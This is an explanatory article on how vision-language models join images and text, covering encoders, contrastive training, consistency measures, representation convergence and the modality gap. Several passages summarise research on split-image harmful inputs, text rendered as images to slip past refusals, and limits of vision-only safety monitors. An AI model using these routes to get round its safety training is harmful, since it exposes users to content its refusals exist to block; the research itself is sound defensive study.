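# Cross-modal semantic consistency in vision-language models: whether image and text alignment holds globally or only locally

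## How vision-language models connect images to text, and what consistency means

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. People use these models to ask about photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and operate software through screenshots. Images and text are two modalities, or forms of information, and most questions about a picture make sense only if the model interprets the picture and the words together. Cross-modal consistency is the degree to which the model does this. Lapses can be simple errors, such as misreading a number, or safety failures, such as complying with a request the model would refuse in writing because part of it arrives as a picture.

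When a user sends a vision-language model a photograph of a cough syrup label and asks about the dose, the model has to bring the pixels and the words into a common form. Most current models do this with three parts in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient. An image encoder turns the photograph into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those vectors into the format that a language model takes in. The language model then writes the answer. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, and most models in Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family use this design.

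### From pixels to visual tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual image encoder, the Vision Transformer. The encoder cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, giving N = HW/P² patches. Each patch starts as a list of colour values (768 for a 16 by 16 patch in three colours), which the encoder multiplies by a learned matrix to get the patch's vector. It then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors pass through layers of self-attention, in which each vector takes up a weighted mixture of all the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch showing the digit 5 can also carry information about the "ml" beside it. The position vectors hold no information about two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the encoder has to learn from data that one patch lies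 above another, and it is not guaranteed to learn this well.

Thousands of patches take a lot of computation for a language model to process, so most systems merge neighbouring ones. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and pools these into 256 visual tokens. A visual token is a vector that the language model processes alongside word tokens, and in Gemma 3 each one covers a region of 56 by 56 pixels. Scaling a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide down to this format shrinks a letter 40 pixels across to 9, so one token has to represent a strip of text about six letters wide.

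In other models, the number of tokens grows with the size of the image. Qwen3-VL produces one token for every 32 by 32 pixels, by the formula in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), so a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels becomes 32 × 24 = 768 tokens. In Gemma 4, the number can also vary, but only up to a maximum that the developer chooses, from 70 to 1,120 tokens. The model resizes the image to fit within that maximum while roughly keeping its proportions. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a simplified example with a maximum of ten tokens. The resized image yields 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the encoder processes them, and pooling in blocks of three by three leaves eight visual tokens.

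The ceiling greatly affects how well a model reads small print but has little effect on many other tasks. When Google DeepMind cut the token budget of its 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from 1,120 to 280, its score fell from 92.0 to 82.8 on InfographicVQA, which asks questions about text-heavy graphics. Its score on MMMU Pro, which covers many academic disciplines, fell only from 76.9 to 75.8. A coarse encoding of the cough-syrup photograph may well preserve the fact that it shows a medicine label but lose the dose.

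Many systems get around the limit by cutting a large image into tiles and encoding each tile as a separate image. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes a typical setup of 448 by 448 pixel tiles with 256 visual tokens each. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that tiling photographs raised the accuracy of current closed models, by 14.5 and 11.1 points on two from Anthropic and by 12.0 and 12.5 points on two from Google. Shrinkage explains only part of this gain, because tiles still added 12.2 and 5.3 points when the Anthropic models received the photograph at full size, perhaps because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

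With tiling, however, patches attend only to other patches in the same tile. If a tile boundary runs down the middle of a dosage table, with ages on one side and millilitres on the other, the encoder doesn't relate the two columns, and the language model has to join them afterwards. To help, some developers add a thumbnail that gives a coarse view of the whole image. The models in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, take two to ten tiles plus an optional thumbnail.

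### What contrastive training aligns

An encoder trained on pictures alone produces vectors with no particular relation to words. The relation usually comes from contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching image-text pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. An embedding is the vector by which a model represents an image, a text or a part of one. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made the method standard with CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and compares every image with every caption. For image i the loss, in the notation of *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), is

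$$\mathcal{L}_i^{I \to T} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^v \cdot \mathbf{z}_i^t / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathbf{z}_i^v \cdot \mathbf{z}_j^t / \tau)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i^v$ is the embedding of image i and $\mathbf{z}_j^t$ is the embedding of caption j. Both are scaled to length 1, so their product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the scores. The fraction is the correct caption's share of the total score, and the loss shrinks towards zero as that share approaches 1. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. A batch of N pairs therefore gives 2N terms, and the full loss is their average.

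CLIP's loss depends on how much more similar an image is to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, not on how high that similarity is. Suppose a batch has three image-caption pairs, τ is 0.05, and the label photograph has similarity 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the other two. The correct caption gets about 96% of the score and the loss is only 0.04, although 0.30 is far from a perfect match. Similarities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70 would give exactly the same loss. Image and text embeddings can therefore occupy separate regions of the space, a separation that researchers call the modality gap.

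Most captions in a random batch describe things like dogs, beaches and shoes, so "a medicine label" is enough to match the image to its caption without the number of millilitres. The loss also contains no term that compares an image patch with a word. *FAST-GOAL* (Choi, Jang and Eom, 2026) describes CLIP as treating the entire image and the full caption as single units. CLIP's captions were also short, with a maximum of 77 tokens in the original model, so the full text of a medicine label would often not fit.

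*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer type of encoder, the type that Qwen3-VL starts from. Its loss treats every pairing of an image with a text as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together, rather than comparing captions against each other. A batch of about 32,000 pairs produces roughly a billion such questions per training step. In the last fifth of training, the developers add two losses for local detail. One trains the encoder to make its representation of a crop match its representation of the whole image. The other hides half the patches and trains the encoder to recover their features from the rest.

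Those additions respond to a mismatch between training and use. The contrastive loss acts on one pooled vector for the whole image, but the language model in a system such as Qwen3-VL receives the separate patch vectors from before the pooling. Training on whole images shapes those patch vectors only indirectly. A good match between a photograph and its caption is therefore evidence about the pooled vector, while the language model uses the patch vectors to find the dose.

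Contrastive training seems to make vision-language models more efficient to train, but it may not be strictly necessary. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares two encoders of equal size, one aligned with language and one trained only on vision. The vision-only encoder did better on pure vision tasks but made the combined model slow to train, and the report concludes that language alignment is still a prerequisite for efficient training. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter version, however, has no image encoder. It uses a single matrix multiplication to project raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model's space. At the highest resolution it scores 88.4 on InfographicVQA, against 89.3 for a larger sibling with an encoder, but at 280 tokens it scores 58.7 against 77.8. The two models differ in size and design, so the comparison is loose, but the results show that a model can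 learn to extract text from images without a separate contrastive stage.

### From encoder to assistant

The projector in Qwen3-VL is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. These tokens enter the language model's input just as word embeddings do, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes for the preceding version, Qwen 2.5 VL. Other designs keep image and text separate for longer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how the original Qwen-VL connected its vision encoder and language model through cross-attention, in which a set of learned query vectors extracts information from the image features.

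Developers usually train the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model, first. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an opening stage that trains only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition. The encoder, projector and language model then train together on more than two trillion tokens, including text-only material to preserve the model's language ability. The Qwen Team also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so that early, detailed features can reach it without passing through the rest of the encoder. The STEP3-VL team tried the same method and found that it sped up training but did not meaningfully improve benchmark results.

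At this point the model can continue a text about a picture, but that doesn't make it a useful or safe assistant. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remaining steps. In instruction training, the model learns from examples of tasks done well. Safety training then teaches it to refuse or warn about harmful requests and adjusts its behaviour towards human preferences and written policies, often by rewarding better answers over worse ones. Developers commonly alternate between the two several times. Google's policies for Gemma 4, for instance, cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. With external safety filters switched off, its testers found few violations of these policies, whether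 the input was text alone or included an image.

### Where image and text meet

In the language model, each token has an internal state at every layer, and a rule called the causal mask lets that state draw only on earlier tokens. As *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) explains, visual tokens can therefore attend to earlier visual tokens and to any text before the image, but not to instructions after it. The image usually comes before the user's question, so the model's states for a cough-syrup label are the same whether the user asks about the dose, the expiry date or the colour of the cap.

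Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B and in SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller open model. They kept the image and the input length fixed, changed the prompt, and recorded the largest change anywhere in the visual tokens' states. It was exactly 0.0 in every layer and on every benchmark. When they moved the prompt in front of the image, the deeper visual states changed by up to 155.7. The zero follows from the mask, so it mostly confirms how the models process their input. The text tokens after the image are therefore the first that can combine both modalities, and only the last token of the prompt can draw on the complete image and the complete request.

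Under this ordering, a safety monitor that uses only the visual tokens must give a photograph the same classification whatever the user asks about it. Such a monitor takes little compute and may catch a picture that is objectionable in itself, but it cannot distinguish a harmless question about a picture from a dangerous one.

Gemma 3 departs from this pattern by letting image tokens attend to each other in both directions (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026), which gives every visual token access to the whole image. T5Gemma 2, a related Google model, goes further by processing visual tokens and input text together in a bidirectional encoder, so the text can affect the visual states from the start. Outsiders cannot say which arrangement closed models use; Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture, for example.

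### Four properties, one label

Researchers use "alignment" and "consistency" for at least four different things, and the cough-syrup label is enough to pull them apart.

Embeddings match when the photograph's vector lies closer to the vector for "the label of a medicine bottle" than to the vectors for captions of other pictures. This can be measured without asking the model any questions, and contrastive training optimises it directly. A model can still fail to read the dose, because two labels that differ only in whether they print 5 ml or 15 ml can match the same caption almost equally well.

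Same-content consistency means that a model gives the same answer whether it receives the content as text or as an image. For example, a user might type out the full text of the label and ask for the dose, then send the photograph and ask again. A model with good embeddings may still give different answers because resizing the photograph made the digits unreadable, or because it handles numbers less reliably as pixels than as typed characters. The encoder-free Gemma 4 could answer consistently even though it has no contrastively trained image embedding. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when a model answers 10 ml both times but the dose on the label is 5 ml.

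In a modality conflict, the image and the text contradict each other. For example, a photographed label gives the dose as 5 ml, but the user writes that it gives 15 ml and asks how many doses the bottle holds. The model should normally point out the disagreement, and if asked what the label says, it should at least answer from the label. Tests of same-content consistency don't cover such conflicts because the two versions they compare agree by design, so a model with a perfect score could still use the typed 15 ml without mentioning the disagreement.

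Joint meaning is meaning that neither the image nor the text carries alone. For example, a photograph might show a syrup labeled for adults only, while the user asks how much to give a four-year-old. Both the label and the question are ordinary, and they don't contradict each other, so a check for conflicting claims may not flag them, but together they call for a warning. A model could transcribe the label flawlessly, give identical answers from the photograph and from the typed text, correct a user who misquotes the label, and still recite the adult dose for the child.

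Zhang and colleagues use a similar example with food. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if it shows spoiled food, while asking for a description is harmless in both cases. Only one of the four combinations of photograph and request is dangerous, and no rule based on a single modality can isolate it. A rule based on the photograph would also block a request to describe the spoiled dish, while a rule based on the wording would allow a request to serve it. The researchers built a separate test around these four combinations because each of the five public safety benchmarks they had audited had a shortcut that used only the image or only the text. They also warn that finding both pieces of information inside a model does not show that the model has combined them.

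Success on joint meaning does not guarantee the other properties either. A model may warn about the child because "Adults only" is printed in large red capitals, yet misread the dose in small type underneath.

### Global and local

The words "global" and "local" cause further confusion, because authors apply them to three different things.

In the embedding space, global alignment means that images and texts share an overall arrangement. If two photographs lie far apart, so do their descriptions, and the large groupings correspond across the whole collection. Local alignment requires only that an image and its caption have corresponding neighbours. For example, photographs of cough syrup may lie near photographs of other syrups, and captions of cough syrup near captions of other syrups, while the distance from syrups to ladders in the image space is unrelated to that distance in the text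 space.

Within a single input, Choi and colleagues use "global" for the complete picture or full caption and "local" for a piece of either one, such as a region of the picture or a single sentence. Local alignment pairs the text "5 ml" with the image patches where it appears. Global alignment also requires the right arrangement, with 5 ml in the row for children and 10 ml in the row for adults. A model can find both numbers and both age groups on the label and still swap the rows. CLIP's training encourages the reverse failure, in which the image and text match well overall but the details are unaccounted for.

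The remaining sense of "local" and "global" concerns the scope of a safety judgement. A judgement is local if it assesses the harmfulness of each piece separately, such as the photograph, the question or one of several images, and global if it assesses what the pieces mean together. Rashid and colleagues found that models that understood divided images about as well as whole ones often failed to apply the refusals they had learned on whole images to divided ones, so their comprehension was more global than their safety judgements.

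None of the three kinds of consistency implies the others. A model can have an embedding space with a well-matched overall structure and still assign doses to the wrong rows, and a model that assigns them correctly may still vet the photograph and the question separately.

A low average rate of such failures is good news for ordinary users, but an attacker needs only one place where the readings diverge. The tests in which Gemma 4 produced few violations sampled from inputs that its testers thought to include, and an attacker can search for one they left out. That input might be a request that the model refuses as typed text but accepts as a picture of text, or a pair of harmless-looking pieces that are never checked together. The developer has to keep the image encoder, the language model, the safety training and any outside filter in agreement over every such combination, many of which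 never appeared in the data used to train the model to refuse.

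## Whether image and text representations share a global structure or only neighbourhoods

There is no obvious reason why a vision model trained only on pictures and a language model trained only on text should organise the world alike. Each turns its inputs into embeddings in its own coordinate system, so the 412th number in one model's embeddings does not correspond to the 412th number in the other's. Researchers can still compare how the embeddings are arranged, for instance by checking whether both models place cough syrup close to eye drops and far from ladders.

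Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision and language models and found that the distances between items in the two kinds of model become more alike as the models get larger. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis held for whole embedding spaces, developers could expect image and text representations to align as models improved, with little special training. However, the evidence came from raw similarity scores, which rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common.

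### Two ways to compare embedding spaces

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the evidence using the same 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They measured global structure and neighbourhoods separately.

The best-known global measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table with one row per photograph and Y a table with one row per caption, and shift every column so that its average is zero. The linear version is

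$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where the bars with an F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high if pairs of items with a large inner product in one space also have a large one in the other. It reaches 1 when a rotation and a uniform change of scale would turn one arrangement into the other, so every distance counts, including those between items that have little to do with each other.

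Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of those distances. For each item i, the researcher lists the k photographs nearest to photograph i and the k captions nearest to caption i, then counts how many items appear on both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two lists and n is the number of items. Only membership of the lists matters, not how near the neighbours are.

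A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Two medicine bottles, two dogs and two ladders are placed on a line. In the image space, the bottles are at 0 and 1, the dogs at 10 and 11, and the ladders at 30 and 31. In the text space, the bottles stay where they are, but the dogs and ladders swap positions. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. However, the first bottle is 10 away from the first dog in the image space and 30 away in the text space, and the correlation between the two sets of 15 pairwise distances is only about 0.04. Linear CKA is about 0.02. A system that looks up the closest match would work perfectly across these two spaces, but one that relied on dogs being closer to medicine than ladders are would fail.

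### Why raw scores rise with model size

Embeddings with more coordinates inflate CKA. Its numerator sums the squared correlations between every image coordinate and every text coordinate. In a finite sample, chance alone makes each of these slightly positive, and wider embeddings add more of them to the sum. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent random data with d_x and d_y coordinates and n items, the expected sum is d_x d_y/(n − 1), which grows with width and shrinks only with more items.

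For two unrelated sets of pure noise with d coordinates each, linear CKA is roughly r/(1 + r), where r = d/(n − 1) and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, this gives about 0.43 for 768 coordinates and about 0.80 for 4,096. Real embeddings concentrate their variation in fewer directions than noise does, so their baseline is probably lower, but it still rises as models get wider.

Chance agreement is a much smaller problem for neighbourhood overlap. If two spaces of n items are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one space has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest in the other, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, this is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, regardless of the number of coordinates.

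Model depth inflates both kinds of score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768. The highest of 768 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144. This inflation grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so the distortions from depth and width add up.

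To remove them, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with what the same pipeline produces on scrambled data. They shuffle the captions so that each photograph is paired with a random one, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The value that marks off the top 5% of results becomes the threshold c. The calibrated score is then

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right)$$

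A raw score of 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity stays at 1. If the study reports the best score over all layers, it must apply the same shuffle to every layer and search again for the best pair after each shuffle, so that the threshold includes the benefit of searching. Correcting each pair of layers separately leaves some of the inflation, as the researchers confirmed on artificial models made of noise.

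### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. CKA rose with model scale before calibration, as Huh and colleagues had reported, but showed no systematic rise afterwards. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, based on how well one space can be rotated onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbourhood overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Large video models showed the same pattern, but small ones matched the text poorly whichever language model was used.

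The agreement did not even extend to distances within a neighbourhood. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby points showed no alignment after calibration. The models increasingly share neighbours, such as eye drops for cough syrup, but the distances to those neighbours do not match.

On this basis the researchers proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic one. It holds that neural networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because two spaces that match fully also have matching neighbourhoods, but the six-item example shows that neighbourhoods can match without a full match.

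"Largely disappears" is a fair description of the global trend, but "disappears" would overstate it, because a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. The correction also removes only what chance can explain. It shows how far a score exceeds the level expected with no relationship, but there is no natural scale for judging whether a score of, say, 0.2 is strong agreement.

### Relations without distances

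You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap mixes up two differences between the measures. CKA uses exact distances across the whole space, while neighbour overlap covers small regions and ignores distances. A low CKA could therefore mean that the models' representations differ in their large-scale layout, or only in their exact distances.

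You et al. built a global measure that compares the links between items rather than the lengths of those links. They computed a minimum spanning tree for the images and another for the captions, then counted the links that appear in both. A minimum spanning tree connects all items with the least total length and no loops. In the six-item example, the image tree runs from the bottles to the dogs to the ladders, while the text tree runs from the bottles to the ladders to the dogs. The two trees share three of their five links.

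You et al. compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, again making 204 pairs, and used the same kind of calibration. The two models in every pair shared more links than chance would produce. This overlap generally grew with model size and correlated almost perfectly with neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968). They conclude that the shared relations extend beyond neighbourhoods to the global structure.

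That conclusion deserves some caution because a spanning tree also captures local structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. In the six-item example, the three links that match are those within the pairs of bottles, dogs and ladders, while the two long links between pairs both differ. Part of the 0.968 may therefore come from the two measures counting the same thing. Comparing only the long links would be a stricter test.

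The finding about distances is firmer. You et al. put both spaces on a common scale, then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference in length cut a link's credit to about 0.39, the local measure kept 39.2% of its original value and the global measure kept 34.9%. When a 1% difference had about the same effect, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but this one also flattened the trend with model size, so larger models are not clearly better at matching distances. The same thing happened with a different definition of distance and with video. The two teams agree on this point but disagree about how much of the layout beyond the neighbourhoods matches when distances are ignored.

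### Agreement in effects on the output

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (November 2026) did find something close to global agreement, but in how a model's internal states affect its output rather than in the states themselves. For each word, they computed the direction in which a small change to the internal state most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then tested whether a single rotation, fitted on some words, would map the directions for other words from one model to another. A rotation preserves every angle and distance, so a good fit requires the whole arrangement of directions to match.

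A rotation between language models from different families recovered 92% of the steering effect of the best possible linear map. Rotation also worked from text to images. Murphy and Brostow took directions from four language models, three of them trained on text alone, and rotated them into the image encoder of a small Qwen3-VL model. They gave the model a picture made of two dog photographs side by side and added the direction for a different object to one half. In 92% of tests, the model's output placed the new object in that half and nowhere else. The success rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own direction for the object and 0% with a rotation fitted on scrambled word pairs.

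The raw image states in the same encoder did not detectably resemble the language models' states. Their similarity was 0.07, below the 0.12 that chance reaches 1% of the time, whereas the similarity for the directions was 0.33. The changes that lead to the word "elephant" can therefore be similar in two models even if a comparison of their ordinary embeddings detects no similarity.

Qwen3-VL learned from images and text together, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test on 19 image classifiers trained only to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered categories. Steering between language models and classifiers still worked both ways in all 437 pairings, but the effect was only 20% to 23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the effect was shared with related categories, so a push towards one breed of dog also raised the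 scores of other breeds. Models that learn from pictures without labels showed no such agreement, and neither did the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 after Murphy and Brostow subtracted what those models' text encoders could explain. The agreement seems to require a model trained to output words or categories, and it may come as much from the vocabulary people use to label things as from the structure of the visual world.

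### How much agreement there is

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides baselines for interpreting neighbourhood scores. On the Wikipedia images, the best match between DINOv3, a vision model trained without text, and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, which means that on average about 1.4 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, compared with 0.1 by chance. Two vision models scored 0.538 on the same images, and two language models scored about 0.5.

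Better captions close part of that gap. On two sets of photographs with careful human descriptions, the best pairings of a vision model with a language model scored above 0.3 but well below 0.5, so the models share some neighbours, but only a minority. About 100 dimensions hold most of this shared structure, compared with the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the language models.

Caption quality also bears on whether the trend that Huh and colleagues observed still holds. Herbst and colleagues report that Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that it did not extend to newer language models. Herbst's team tested 21 language models. With short, noisy captions, alignment correlated weakly to moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 0.46 on the Wikipedia set and 0.26 on another, though the lower figure could easily be chance. With detailed human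 captions the correlation was 0.66, and shortening those captions to a tenth of their length left it at 0.59, so the quality of the description matters more than its length. Alignment correlated even more strongly with scores on a test of school science, at 0.73, but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems, so better reasoning about numbers, at least, does not seem to bring a model's representations closer to those of a vision model.

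What counts as a neighbourhood also depends on the size of the collection. Koepke's team found that overlap falls if the collection grows while the number of neighbours stays at ten, but remains stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Ten out of 1,024 is about 1%. At that resolution, two models can both place a photograph among other medicine labels but differ in which labels with a 5 ml dose they place closest together. In a collection of a million images, ten neighbours would be 0.001%, and the agreement these studies report would be much weaker.

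Most of the models in this research learned from images alone or from text alone, so the results show what images and text have in common. They do not by themselves show how a model trained on image-text pairs behaves, because paired training can add agreement or distort it, and even closely matching neighbourhoods would not guarantee that the model gives matching answers to an image and to equivalent text.

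The joint models that Herbst and colleagues included for comparison support this. Despite their contrastive training, CLIP and SigLIP 2 had lower neighbour overlap than the best pairings of separately trained models. A newer joint model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, had the highest of all. One plausible reason for the lower overlap in CLIP and SigLIP 2 is that contrastive training doesn't require a photograph's neighbours to match those of its caption. Another is that their text encoders are much weaker than current language models.

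### The modality gap

Neighbour overlap and CKA cannot detect an offset between image and caption embeddings, because both compare images only with images and captions only with captions. Their scores would stay the same if every caption embedding shifted by the same vector, however large. Such a shift matters in a joint model, which compares images with captions directly. Almost all contrastively trained models have an offset between the two sets of embeddings, called the modality gap.

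The simplest way to measure the gap is to take the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) uses the angle between the means instead. Others train a simple classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings, with 50% accuracy meaning that the two are mixed. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained CLIP further on captioned photographs and measured a distance of 0.88 between the means, where the maximum for embeddings of length 1 is 2. Their classifier was right 99.98% of the time.

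Image and text embeddings can have the same mean and still form separate groups, as a ring and the dot at its centre do. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how far each caption lies from its tenth-nearest image and compare this with the same distance for images. The two sets of distances still differed clearly after the means were shifted together, so a small distance between means is weak evidence that a model has mixed its modalities.

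### Why training leaves a gap

The lowest possible contrastive loss requires each image and its caption to map to the same point, which would leave no gap between image and text embeddings. But the loss only compares the similarity of matching pairs with that of mismatched pairs, so a model can get very close to the minimum while image and text embeddings remain far apart. Researchers disagree about why training leaves this gap.

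The oldest explanation of the modality gap starts with the untrained model, in which each encoder squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone and the two cones point in different directions. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, work out what contrastive training does from there. For each caption, the gradient combines a pull towards its own image with a push away from images in general. The push is stronger for captions closer to the image group. In the first phase of training, this flattens each group along the line between the two groups, until all captions share one position on that line and all images share another. In the second phase, the pull and push cancel along that line, so the gap remains while training aligns the representations in the other directions.

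The cancellation requires balanced comparison weights, meaning that each caption receives a total weight of 1 from all the images and each image receives a total weight of 1 from all the captions. Chowers and colleagues found that this holds approximately late in training. As a result, the gap vector is orthogonal to the differences among images and to the differences among captions, so it encodes an embedding's modality but nothing about its content.

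Yi and colleagues argue that the cones do not cause the gap. They prove that the loss is lowest when there is no gap, even if each modality must stay in a cone. A gap remains at the minimum only if the embeddings have collapsed into two different flat subspaces, and its size is then the smallest angle that the subspaces allow. They observe such a collapse in CLIP and call it the true origin of the gap. Chowers and colleagues reply that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap, and their simulations produced one from groups that varied equally in every direction. Both sets of proofs can be correct because Yi's team describe the point where the loss is lowest, while Chowers's team describe training, which may never reach that point.

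Mager and colleagues attribute the modality gap to a low temperature, which makes the loss very sensitive to small differences in similarity. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on two altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no initial gap or real difference in modality. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.75 still appeared, and a classifier could always tell the two encoders' outputs apart. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the gap was about 0.07.

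The proposed explanation is that training reduces the loss on wrongly matched pairs by shrinking differences in similarity. If a wrong caption scores 0.05 higher than the right one, the loss is about 0.05 divided by the temperature, or 5 at a temperature of 0.01. A model that cannot fix the mistake can still halve this loss by halving all its differences in similarity. Over many mistakes, this squeezes the captions into a tight cluster away from the images. CLIP's temperature also settles at 0.01 during training, so the conditions match, although the digit encoders were tiny.

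This experiment shows that a gap can appear without separate starting points, so they are not necessary for one. They may still contribute to the gap in CLIP, which does have separate starting points and to which Chowers's analysis applies. Uneven information may also contribute, since one short caption can fit many photographs.

### What shrinking the gap does to robustness

Chowers and colleagues argue that the gap makes a model's choices more fragile even if it carries no information about content, and a small calculation shows how.

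Let the third coordinate stand for the gap. An image has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, g), and two candidate captions have (1, 0, −g) and (0, 1, −g). Multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up gives the first caption a score of 0.8 − g² and the second 0.6 − g². The first wins by 0.2 whatever g is, so accuracy doesn't depend on the gap. Now suppose that something disturbs the second caption's embedding. The most damaging disturbance points in the same direction as the image's embedding, which has a length of √(1 + g²), and a longer image embedding multiplies its effect. The smallest change that makes the second caption win is therefore

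$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

The smallest change that flips the choice is 0.2 when g = 0 and 0.09 when g = 2. A g of 2 exaggerates the problem, because if we scale the embeddings to length 1, the distance of 0.88 that Mager's team measured would correspond to a g of about 0.5, for which the smallest change is 0.18.

Chowers and colleagues prove more generally that moving an embedding across an orthogonal gap towards the other modality makes its nearest match more likely to stay the same when random noise is added to the candidates. The move itself doesn't change any matches, because it changes the squared distance between a given image and every caption by the same amount.

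In real models the gap vector is only roughly orthogonal to the differences among captions, so the researchers remove the part that lies along those differences and shift the captions by the rest. This requires no retraining. When they added random noise to the text embeddings, the models' choices changed less often as the gap closed, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. Closing the gap also reduced the damage from storing embeddings at lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory.

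Rewording is a harder test. Changing the template around a class name, for instance from "a photo of a dog" to "photograph of the dog", can lower CLIP's accuracy by more than six points. Such changes move embeddings along the differences among captions, where the theory provides no guarantee. Accuracy on reworded answers still rose. None of this is a defence against an attacker, who would choose the most damaging disturbance instead of a random one.

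### When closing the gap does harm

Other ways of closing the gap have made models worse. Mager and colleagues compared several. For each one, they trained CLIP further on the same captioned photographs, then tested it on ImageNet, a set of pictures in 1,000 categories, and on finding the right caption for a photograph.

| Training | Distance between means | ImageNet accuracy | Right caption ranked first |
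|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 51.9% | 75.8% |
| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 15.5% | 49.7% |
| Extra terms that reward closeness | 0.12 | 43.6% | 76.3% |
| Mixed comparisons, 1% | 0.12 | 54.0% | 75.8% |
| Mixed comparisons, 50% | 0.05 | 46.3% | 75.2% |

A high temperature nearly eliminated the gap, but ImageNet accuracy fell by more than two-thirds. A simple classifier could still identify the objects in a photograph from the model's embeddings, and did so far better than before, with average precision rising from 18 to 70. The model became worse at distinguishing close alternatives, an ability that the sharp comparisons at a low temperature encourage.

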